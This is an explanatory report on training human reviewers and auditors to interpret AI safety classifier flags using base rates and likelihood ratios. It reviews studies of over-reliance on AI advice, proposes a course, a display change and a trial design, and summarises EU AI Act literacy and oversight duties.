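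The advice still affected people's answers. Before seeing the dengue-heavy model's advice, participants chose dengue about 0.7 times as often as the common cold, and afterwards 1.1 times as often. With the balanced model, the ratio fell from about 0.6 to 0.5. I calculated these ratios by multiplying the coefficients of von Felten and colleagues' statistical model. As participants worked through the dengue-heavy model's cases, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the advice for each patient. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased AI made base-rate neglect worse over time and that a balanced one reduced it.

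That conclusion is less secure than the finding on reliance. The patients came from an artificial dataset with equal numbers of each disease, so dengue was not rare among them, even if the instructions had led people to expect otherwise. "Dengue" could therefore be the right answer for a patient and still count towards base-rate neglect. Von Felten and colleagues also changed this part of their analysis after registering their plans, and they label it exploratory. Their statistical model appears to treat about 11,000 answers from only 46 people as independent, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The fall in AI reliance from 55% to 12% is too large for the small sample to explain, but an experiment with 46 laypeople and invented patients provides little evidence of how much the effect would vary among professionals.

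Von Felten and colleagues recommend balanced training data, but a screening tool trained this way also needs its scores adjusted for the real base rate. Without that adjustment, a model trained on equal numbers of colds, influenza and dengue would diagnose dengue much too often in Europe. The same applies to safety classifiers trained on an even mix of prompts.

### Help with checking an AI's answer

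Some AI safety researchers study scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested two simple aids for people judging an AI's answers. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. Its actual accuracy was 75%. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and each had two possible answers.

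In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, talked to the AI and could then revise their answers. Half of them read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. The arguments were meant to stop them from settling on one side too early, but did not significantly improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 69% without. Always copying the AI's answer would have scored 75%.

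The participants gave probabilities before and after, so it is possible to work out how much weight they gave the AI. On a two-option question, an AI that is right 75% of the time provides a likelihood ratio of 75% ÷ 25%, or 3. People who had not read the arguments moved towards the AI's answer as if its ratio were about 5. Those who had read them moved as if it were about 2.9, almost exactly what the AI's record justified. (The comparison is rough, because the conversation could supply evidence beyond the answer itself.)

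On this measure, the arguments stopped people from trusting the AI too much. People who had read them were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance. But their final probabilities were worse overall, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for the others (lower is better). An average effective likelihood ratio can be right even when many individuals give the AI too much weight and others too little. Also, because the AI was usually right, people who trusted it too much often did well.

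The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same AI, that they could investigate to check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Among the first 67 people to finish, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful to a non-expert, so better suggestions might have helped.

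If everyone spent the suggested 20 minutes, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research and were slightly less accurate than if they had copied the AI. The research also made them more confident in the AI's wrong answers, even among those who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, because people who had already seen the AI's answer may have taken support for any part of its explanation as support for the whole. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answers and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others did very badly. With scores this varied, ten people are too few to show how accurate people usually are without AI.

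Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who had exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. If so, a reviewer adds most by having information the classifier didn't have, such as how the user has behaved over several months, and may add much less by rereading the text it has already scored.

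### Short lessons about how AI works

Puppart and Aru tested whether a lesson would stop students from accepting wrong answers. One group spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other group read only a short general introduction.

| | Full text (19 students) | Introduction only (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 63% | 81% |
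| Accepted wrong advice | 49% | 56% |

The students accepted less wrong advice with the full text, but that drop could easily be chance. They also accepted less correct advice, and that drop was statistically significant. They became more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. If anything they became worse, since the gap between the two rows is 14 percentage points with the full text and 25 without it. With so few students, the true effect could be quite different. Puppart and Aru also removed five people who had rushed through the full text, and removing careless readers from only one group can distort a comparison.

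Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. Chiang and Yin told people when to be suspicious, which may be more useful than listing everything that can go wrong. Puppart and Aru also cite 2023 work by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that teaching AI literacy helped students better regulate their use of a language model in a science task.

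Wrong AI advice can mislead people even after a long course on AI. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour programme on AI. When researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's suggestions, the physicians' diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower than those of colleagues who received suggestions without errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

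The same lesson may also affect people differently. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that a tutorial improved reliance on AI among people who had overestimated their own performance and worsened it among those who had underestimated theirs. Part of this pattern might have appeared without a tutorial. People who overestimate themselves on a first set of tasks include many who were unlucky on it and would tend to improve on the next set anyway, while those who underestimate themselves include many who were lucky and would tend to do worse. If the tutorial did contribute to the difference, that would be a good reason to find out how reviewers rate themselves before training them.

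Knowing more about AI and trusting it less are separate effects. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about language models by playing the part of one in training. They rated their own AI literacy higher than 133 people who had not done this rated theirs, but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. A company that judged a course by a questionnaire on AI literacy could easily mistake higher scores for better use of the classifier.

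### Telling people how often the AI is wrong

Instead of teaching a general lesson, a developer could state the system's error rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with an imaginary disease. Participants classified tissue images by whether dark or light cells were more common, a rule they could apply without help. An AI gave advice on 60 images, and participants then classified another 25 alone. The AI's mistakes were either all false positives or all false negatives.

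In the first experiment, with 175 people, some read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, some read that it was correct 80% of the time, and some received no figure. The two figures are equivalent, but people who read about errors followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions than people who read about accuracy. Earlier research is inconclusive on whether this wording matters. Vicente and Matute describe work by Kim and Song in which people given either figure were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than people given none, and the wording made no difference.

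In a second experiment with 198 people, a general warning about errors and biases in AI also helped. But in a third, with 243 people, those who had read the warning and then worked with the AI still made more errors than those who had no AI. The task also makes warnings look more effective, because anyone who responded to one by ignoring the AI completely would have done well. On a harder task, ignoring the AI would mean losing good advice, as happened to Puppart and Aru's students.

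An overall error rate is also different from a positive predictive value. Suppose that half of the tissue samples are diseased and that all of an AI's 20% errors are false positives. It flags every diseased sample and 40% of the healthy ones, so a positive result is right 71% of the time and a negative result is always right. If the errors are all false negatives, these figures are reversed. "Wrong 20% of the time" describes both systems and would mislead people about either one. The difference is even larger for the safety classifier in the running example, which is wrong about only 1% of all conversations even though 92% of its flags are false alarms.

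### Showing how confident the AI is

A graded alarm shows how strong the evidence is, for example by marking some flags as high confidence. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 373 people read short statements about events such as car accidents and judged whether each was true or a lie. They saw a fictitious lie detector's verdict beside each statement, on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to 50 (certainly true), and answered on the same scale. The detector was 89% accurate for some participants and only 54% accurate for others.

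People moved away from the detector's verdict much more when it called a statement a lie than when it called it true. Their answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" in the first case and 5 points closer to "lie" in the second. They also moved further from a lie verdict the more confident it was, and Loconte and colleagues conclude that people reject confident accusations.

The scale itself produces part of that last effect. Someone who ignored the detector and left every answer at zero would be about 5 points from an "indecisive" verdict and about 45 from a "very confident" one. The scale cannot explain why accusations fared worse than verdicts of truth. Loconte and colleagues point to people's habit of assuming that others are honest and to the social cost of calling someone a liar.

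The habit may be reasonable outside the experiment. If the detector is equally accurate on truths and lies, an accuracy of 89% gives an accusation a likelihood ratio of 89 ÷ 11, or about 8. Someone who believes that 1 statement in 10 is a lie should then be only 47% sure that an accused statement is a lie. In the experiment, half of the statements were lies, so the same accusation should have left people 89% sure. The instructions mentioned both truths and lies but did not give the proportions.

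This kind of caution still reduced the participants' accuracy. Loconte and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen true statement would receive a higher truth rating than a randomly chosen lie. It was 90% for the accurate detector alone and 76% for people who used it. With the poor detector, people scored 57% and the detector scored 54%, but the difference was not significant.

These results suggest that reviewers may resist a classifier's verdicts against users, but they do not show whether graded alarms work. Loconte and colleagues assigned the confidence levels at random, so a "very confident" verdict was no more likely to be right than an "indecisive" one. The likelihood ratio was about 8 at every level, so participants lost no information by ignoring the detector's confidence. In the running example, the top score band had a likelihood ratio of 1,200 and the lower band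 about 32. A fair test of graded alarms would use levels with similarly different likelihood ratios and check whether people act on the difference.

### Judging the case before seeing the flag

A review system could also hide the classifier's output until the reviewer has formed an opinion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw an AI's findings at the same time as the X-ray. Others had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the findings, and they rarely changed it afterwards.

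Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took about as long as the others, found the AI less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so the others gained a little accuracy by agreeing with it more often, but they also accepted more of its wrong advice, which limited the gain.

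In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people compared faces with advice from an AI, and delaying the advice did not significantly improve their overall performance. When participants could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. Those who didn't ask did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. Changing when people see the advice therefore alters how much they rely on it without making them better at knowing when to rely on it. Delaying the advice may not be possible for a reviewer who works through a queue of flags, because the classifier has already flagged every case in the queue.

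### Missing harm when most cases are harmless

Abnormalities were rare in the radiologists' task, as harmful cases usually are for reviewers. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (7%) were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have been right 93% of the time while missing all 91. In the running example, a reviewer who dismissed all 1,089 flags would be correct on about 92% of them but miss all 90 harmful conversations. Feedback on overall accuracy alone will therefore reward reviewers for dismissing cases.

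Fogliato and colleagues did not test whether feedback or practice reduces misses. Instructions on method may not be enough, since they did not protect the fingerprint trainees described earlier. Practice would have to include more harmful cases than reviewers normally see, or they would rarely get the chance to miss one and learn from it. But this could also teach them to expect too many harmful cases in real work.

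Reviewers also learn from everyday work with a classifier, and they can pick up its mistakes. When Vicente and Matute's participants later classified images alone, some repeated the AI's characteristic mistake, although the warnings reduced this. Vicente and Matute also describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians, apparently without intending to, changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI model's predictions. A reviewer who has spent months with a classifier that wrongly flags crime fiction could come to see the genre as suspicious, and would then be less likely to correct the classifier's mistakes.

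## How to design and test a course for staff who audit AI systems

A likelihood-ratio course for safety reviewers has to combine methods that worked on students with methods nobody has tried. The course proposed here takes an hour and three quarters, with a 25-minute refresher about eight weeks later. In the table, "tested" means a controlled trial found a benefit in people other than reviewers. "Inferred" means results from a related task suggest a benefit. "Untested" means only mathematics or common sense supports the step.

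| Step | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn percentages into counts with a double tree | 35 | Tested |
| Read the odds off the tree and multiply by the likelihood ratio | 15 | Inferred |
| Predict how the answer changes with the base rate | 10 | Tested, with modest gains |
| Practise with ratios from the reviewers' own classifiers | 10 | Inferred |
| Interpret the absence of a flag | 5 | Inferred |
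| Handle score bands and second flags | 15 | Inferred |
| Decide when to distrust the stated ratio | 15 | Untested |
| Refresher after about eight weeks | 25 | Untested |

Auditors who check a classifier need every step, but reviewers who only work through a queue may need much less, especially if their screen already shows the probability of harm.

### From percentages to odds

The first 35 minutes follow the double-tree course, which had the best results in the trial by Steib and colleagues. Courses in that trial spent about 22 minutes on instruction and 10 on an exercise with individual feedback. Reviewers would learn the terms, watch an instructor fill in a tree, then draw and fill in their own.

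Next, the instructor points to the two groups of flagged cases on the tree and writes them as odds. If a classifier flags 80% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones, the odds that a conversation is harmful are 40 times higher among flagged conversations than among all conversations. This 40 is the likelihood ratio. Reviewers who have just filled in the counts can see why the odds are multiplied by 40, which should help them remember the method, although nobody has tested this.

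*How to Train Novices in Bayesian Reasoning* lists three skills that a course should cover: calculating the probability, judging what happens when an input changes, and explaining the result. Auditors need to be able to explain results because they report to people who have not taken the course. Each exercise could end with a plain sentence for a colleague, such as "about 7 in every 100 flagged conversations are harmful".

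No example should start from prior odds of 1, because a learner who ignores the base rate can still get the right answer. The video lesson for mock jurors had this flaw, and so does a question that law students answered in all three of Steib and colleagues' tests. In it, a suspect has a 50% chance of knowing about a crime, and a polygraph reacts to 85% of people who know and 10% of people who don't. The right answer is 89.5%, which a student could also get by ignoring the base rate and dividing 85 by 95. In a course for reviewers, most examples should have base rates well below 1%, lower than in most of the questions the students practised on.

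### An exercise with its answer

> A classifier screens conversations for requests for help with fraud. In this stream, 1 conversation in 500 contains such a request. The classifier flags 80% of those conversations and 2% of the others. It has flagged a conversation that you have not read yet. What is the probability that this conversation contains such a request? What would the probability be in a stream where 1 conversation in 20 contains one?

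For the first stream, reviewers imagine 100,000 conversations and fill in the tree.

| Level of the tree | Counts |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 100,000 |
| By content | 200 harmful; 99,800 harmless |
| By content and flag | 160 harmful, flagged; 40 harmful, not flagged; 1,996 harmless, flagged; 97,804 harmless, not flagged |
| By flag | 2,156 flagged; 97,844 not flagged |
| All conversations | 100,000 |

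The answer is 160 ÷ 2,156, or 7.4%. Reviewers then check it with odds. The prior odds are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499, and the likelihood ratio is 80% ÷ 2%, or 40. The posterior odds are therefore 40 to 499, which gives a probability of 40 ÷ 539, again 7.4%. In the second stream, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 40 to 19 and the probability is 68%.

Two wrong answers to the first question deserve their own feedback.

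If the reviewer answers 80%, the feedback reads, "You gave the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags. The question is what share of flagged conversations are harmful. Of the 2,156 flagged conversations on your tree, how many are harmful?"

If the reviewer answers 98%, the feedback should read, "You have probably started from odds of 1 to 1 and multiplied by 40. This stream has 499 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so the odds before the flag are 1 to 499. Multiply those by 40 and try again."

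Software can choose the right feedback automatically, because each of these mistakes produces a predictable number. Steib and colleagues list seven typical wrong answers. One of them, dividing the true positives by the false positives and reporting the result as a probability, matters more in a course that teaches odds. In the first stream it gives 160 ÷ 1,996, or 8.0%, which is so close to the correct 7.4% that a trainer might let it pass. In the second stream it gives 40 ÷ 19, or 211%, which the reviewer can see is wrong. This is partly why the exercise needs both streams.

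### Practice with the ratios that reviewers will see

The next exercises should use likelihood ratios, including small ones, from the reviewers' own classifiers. Mock jurors may have treated all ratios up to about 100 as equally small, so reviewers need practice telling a ratio of 6 from one of 80.

The fraud example can also supply the harder problems, so that reviewers don't have to learn a new scenario for each one. Of the 97,844 unflagged conversations, 40 are harmful, or about 1 in 2,400. Suppose an auditor reads 500 unflagged conversations at random and finds nothing harmful. This would happen about 82% of the time even with 40 harmful conversations missed, so the auditor has learned very little about how many the classifier misses.

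Reviewers split the flags into two score bands. The top band contains 50% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 500. The lower band contains 30% and 1.9%, a ratio of about 16. About half of the flags in the top band are correct, compared with 3% in the lower band.

A second classifier then flags the same conversation. Across all conversations, it catches 75% of harmful ones and flags 3% of harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is 25. Multiplying the odds of 40 to 499 by 25 gives a 67% probability of harm. Reviewers then learn that the second classifier flags 25% of the harmless conversations flagged by the first. If it still catches 75% of the harmful ones, its ratio for these conversations is only 3, and the probability of harm is 19%. Doing both calculations shows reviewers how much they can overestimate the probability of harm by assuming that two classifiers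 make independent mistakes.

Some practice flags should be false alarms on realistic conversations. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors in training were better at spotting them later.

### When to distrust the stated ratio

A lesson that only warns reviewers about bad ratios could make them reject good ones, as happened when school students read about ChatGPT's faults. The exercises should therefore mix cases where the stated ratio still applies with cases where it doesn't.

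| Situation | Right response |
|---|---|
| The developer lowered the threshold yesterday. | Ask for a new ratio. |
| The stream now consists of messages from bank fraud investigators. | Ask for a ratio measured on similar messages. |
| Fraud requests have become ten times as common but look the same as before. | Keep the ratio and change the prior odds. |
| A colleague points out that the classifier makes mistakes. | Keep the ratio, which already takes mistakes into account. |
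| The ratio describes breaches of the fraud policy, and the reviewer must decide whether to call the police. | Ask for a ratio for imminent harm, or treat the flag only as a reason to read further. |
| The auditors measured no false alarms in 100 harmless cases. | Treat the ratio as very uncertain, because the true false-positive rate could be about 3%. |

The trainer should count both how often reviewers trust a ratio that doesn't apply and how often they reject one that does. A reviewer who always answers "ask for a new ratio" would catch every bad ratio, but the work would stop whenever a flag appeared.

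### Changing the display instead

Software can do the whole calculation. A review screen could show, "About 7 in 100 flags in this stream are harmful. Last checked on 1 December." Reviewers would not need to draw a tree, they would not forget how to read the sentence after eight weeks, and those with weak mathematics would see the same number as everyone else.

Displaying counts also takes less staff time. The course and the refresher would take 300 reviewers a total of 650 hours, and the company would have to repeat both for new staff. Among the medical students in the one-hour class, showing counts seemed to help about as much as the teaching did, so a company has little reason to make reviewers convert percentages to counts when software could do it.

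For an established stream, the company does not need a likelihood ratio to produce the figure it displays. It can take a random sample of recent flags, have experienced reviewers judge them carefully, and count how many are harmful. Those reviewers should not see the displayed figure. If they saw "7 in 100" and became quicker to dismiss cases, the next estimate would come out lower, and over time the estimates would seem to confirm that few flags are harmful.

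The weakness of this approach is that one wrong number affects every reviewer at once. If the software used the 68% from the second fraud stream in the first, every reviewer would start with a probability about nine times too high. A new stream has no reviewed flags to count, so someone has to estimate its base rate and decide whether the old likelihood ratio applies, and that person needs the full course.

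Even with a good display, reviewers still have to learn a few things:

- The number describes flagged cases before anyone reads them, and the content of a conversation can move the probability a long way.
- The words that triggered the flag are already part of the number, so a reviewer should not count them again.
- A probability of 7% can justify escalating a case if missing it would be bad enough.
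- The number applies to one stream and one version of the classifier.

A reviewer could probably learn these points in 20 minutes, with examples. An auditor also needs to know how to check the display. Suppose it shows an 8% chance that a flag is harmful, and the auditor carefully judges 400 randomly chosen flags. If the display is right, about 32 should be harmful, though the count would usually vary between 21 and 43 by chance. A count of 38 is within that range, but 60 would be strong evidence that the display is wrong.

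The evidence supports changing the display first, giving all reviewers the 20-minute lesson, and reserving the full course for auditors and anyone who sets up a new stream. The medical students did best when they had taken the class and also saw counts, which gives some reason to expect that training adds to the benefit of a good display. A trial would need to test whether it adds enough to justify 650 hours.

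### Numeracy, refreshers and the order of case and score

A mixed group of staff will learn at different speeds. Steib and colleagues found that students with better mathematics grades improved more, and they compare this to the "Matthew effect", in which people who start with an advantage pull further ahead. Even with the double tree, the weaker students got more than half of their answers wrong eight weeks later. A company could test everyone briefly at the end of the session and offer more practice to those who need it, instead of moving on after a fixed time.

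The review software could also include a blank double tree. Students in the trial had to draw the diagram from memory, and fewer of them did so after eight weeks. Steib and colleagues suggest that weaker students may depend most on a diagram's support. Reviewers don't need to draw it from memory, so a blank tree could prevent much of the forgetting, though nobody has tested that.

The refresher should begin with two unfamiliar problems that reviewers solve without help. Anyone who solves both can skip the repeated material and move on to what has changed, such as new thresholds or new streams. Eight weeks is a convenient interval because researchers measured the forgetting at that point, but a refresher after four weeks might work better. Reviewers also need a brief update whenever a developer changes a classifier, however recently they took the course.

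The order in which reviewers see the case and the score may also matter. Sterz and colleagues describe how a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant may pay more attention to facts that fit it. They discuss two remedies: making people think about a case for a while before they decide, and hiding the output until they have formed an opinion. The first seems to partly reduce the effect, but people accept the system less. The second also has a drawback, since the radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's findings accepted less of its right advice as well as less of its wrong advice.

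When staff should see the classifier's output depends on their job. An auditor who is measuring a classifier's error rates should judge a mixture of flagged and unflagged cases without knowing which is which, because labels influenced by the classifier would make it look more accurate than it is. A reviewer working through a queue already knows that every case was flagged. A sensible but untested compromise would be for the software to show this reviewer the general figure for the stream at the start, and the score for each case only after the reviewer has recorded a provisional judgement.

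Paperwork can undo the benefit of any of these measures. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report whenever they overrule a system may stop overruling it. A company that wants independent judgements should ask for the same explanation whether or not the reviewer agrees with the classifier.

### A trial with four groups

A trial could settle how much the course and the display each contribute. It should recruit people who already review flags for a living and assign them at random to one of four groups:

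| | Current display | Display with the probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| **No course** | Untrained group | Display-only group |
| **Course** | Course-only group | Combined group |

The untrained and display-only groups should spend the same amount of time on an unrelated session, such as a policy update, so that a break from work or attention from a trainer can't explain the result. They can take the course after the trial. Before assigning reviewers to groups, the researchers should give them a short numeracy test and use the scores to balance the groups.

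Everyone takes a test before the session, another after it on the same day, and a third about eight weeks later. The refresher comes after the third test so that the researchers can tell how long the effects of the original course lasted. Each test should use new cases, with base rates and likelihood ratios that did not appear in the course. If the researchers write three versions of the test and randomize the order in which each person takes them, they won't mistake an unusually easy version for an improvement in skill.

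Reviewers may work differently on the job than in a quiet test, so the researchers could also place cases with known answers in the live queue during the eight weeks. Reviewers should know that the queue contains such cases but not which ones they are. Their answers would show whether trained reviewers still use the method when they are tired or in a hurry, and whether reviewers begin to skim when they see a low probability.

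Reviewers who share an office may also teach one another. If someone from the combined group shows an untrained colleague how to draw a tree, the untrained group improves and the course looks less useful than it is. Assigning everyone on a team to the same group would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need more people.

### What the tests should ask

Each test should ask for beliefs, calculations and decisions separately, since a reviewer can get one right and another wrong.

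To measure beliefs, the researchers should ask each reviewer for odds before and after showing the flag. Morrison and colleagues recommend a format with two boxes. Here, one box would read "harmful is ___ times as likely as harmless" and the other "harmless is ___ times as likely as harmful". The reviewer enters a number of 1 or more in one of them, so the odds have no upper limit in either direction.

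Morrison and colleagues note that a scale from 0 to 100 may discourage answers such as 0.1 or 99.9. The bottom of the scale matters more for reviewers, who mostly deal with rare harms. Suppose a reviewer correctly believes that 0.1% of conversations are harmful and that a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 raises this to 8%. If the form accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 99, the reviewer has to enter 1% and then 8%. Converting these to odds and dividing the second by the first gives an effective likelihood ratio of about 9. The researchers would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had given the flag a tenth of its proper weight.

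After reviewers give their own odds, they should also state the odds that someone with the same prior odds would reach by fully trusting the stated ratio. This lets researchers distinguish doubt about the ratio from poor arithmetic. In some test cases, reviewers should doubt the ratio, for example because the classifier's threshold has changed. If reviewers' own odds agree with the stated ratio in these cases, researchers should mark that as a mistake.

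To score decisions, the researchers need to state how bad each error is. Suppose the penalty is 20 points for a miss and 1 point for a false alarm, and 8 of the 100 flagged conversations in a test are harmful.

| Reviewer's decisions | Correct | Misses | False alarms | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismisses every case | 92 | 8 | 0 | 160 |
| Escalates every case | 8 | 0 | 92 | 92 |
| Reads carefully | 83 | 2 | 15 | 55 |

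The reviewer who dismisses everything has the highest percentage correct but loses the most points, so researchers who reported only accuracy would rank the worst reviewer first. They should also publish misses and false alarms separately, because another company might weigh the two kinds of error differently.

If the course improves calculations but not decisions, it may still be worthwhile for auditors, who have to calculate. It would not be worth giving to everyone who works through a review queue.

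### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose that 30% of untrained reviewers would pass the test after eight weeks, and that the researchers want to detect a rise to 50%. With the usual significance level of 5% and an 80% chance (called power) of detecting a rise of that size, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50] ÷ (0.50 − 0.30)²

n = 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04 ≈ 90

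The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the results would vary by chance in each group. Four groups of 90 make 360 people, so the trial would have to start with about 450 if a fifth left before the last test. Steib and colleagues lost none of the 515 students in their trial, who each received about $75 only if they came to all three tests.

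Smaller effects require far more people:

| Comparison | People per group |
|---|---|
| 30% against 50% | 90 |
| 30% against 50%, with a stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons with the untrained group | 120 |
| 70% against 80% | 290 |
| 30% against 39% | about 430 |

The third row might describe what the full course adds for reviewers who already have a good display. A trial with 90 people per group would probably miss that benefit, so a non-significant result would not show that training adds nothing. The last row has a gain of 9 points, which is what the course on natural frequencies alone achieved after eight weeks. The double-tree course had an advantage of 32 points, which a trial with 90 per group could easily detect.

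The researchers can measure the course's effect more precisely with the same participants by comparing all 180 people who took the course with all 180 who did not. This works if the course helps about equally with either display. They should also teach the course individually on computers, because people who share a class tend to get similar results. With classes of 15, even a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' results would raise the number of people needed in each group from 90 to about 150.

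Few companies have hundreds of reviewers to spare, so several might have to run the trial together. A single company could test the display with far fewer people by showing each reviewer one version on some cases and the other version on the rest. It can't test the course this way, because reviewers can't unlearn the method.

### What EU law requires

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that develop AI systems or use them professionally must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The Act does not prescribe a course, and companies do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. It originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) relaxed this in July 2026, on the grounds that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened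 smaller firms. The current requirement also covers contractors who operate AI systems on a company's behalf, as many reviewers do.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) advises companies to keep records of their training, evaluate it and offer refreshers when systems change. It adds that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. Records from a trial like the one above would be good evidence that a company had taken this duty seriously.

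Stricter rules apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to enable the people who oversee these systems to interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it. Companies that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the July changes left this requirement intact. They did delay it, and according to the European Commission, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as certain law enforcement systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

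A classifier that screens chatbot conversations is not automatically high-risk, so many reviewers will fall only under the weaker literacy duty. None of these provisions mentions likelihood ratios or base rates, but an overseer who believes a flag means an 80% probability of harm, when the true figure is 7%, is not interpreting the output correctly.
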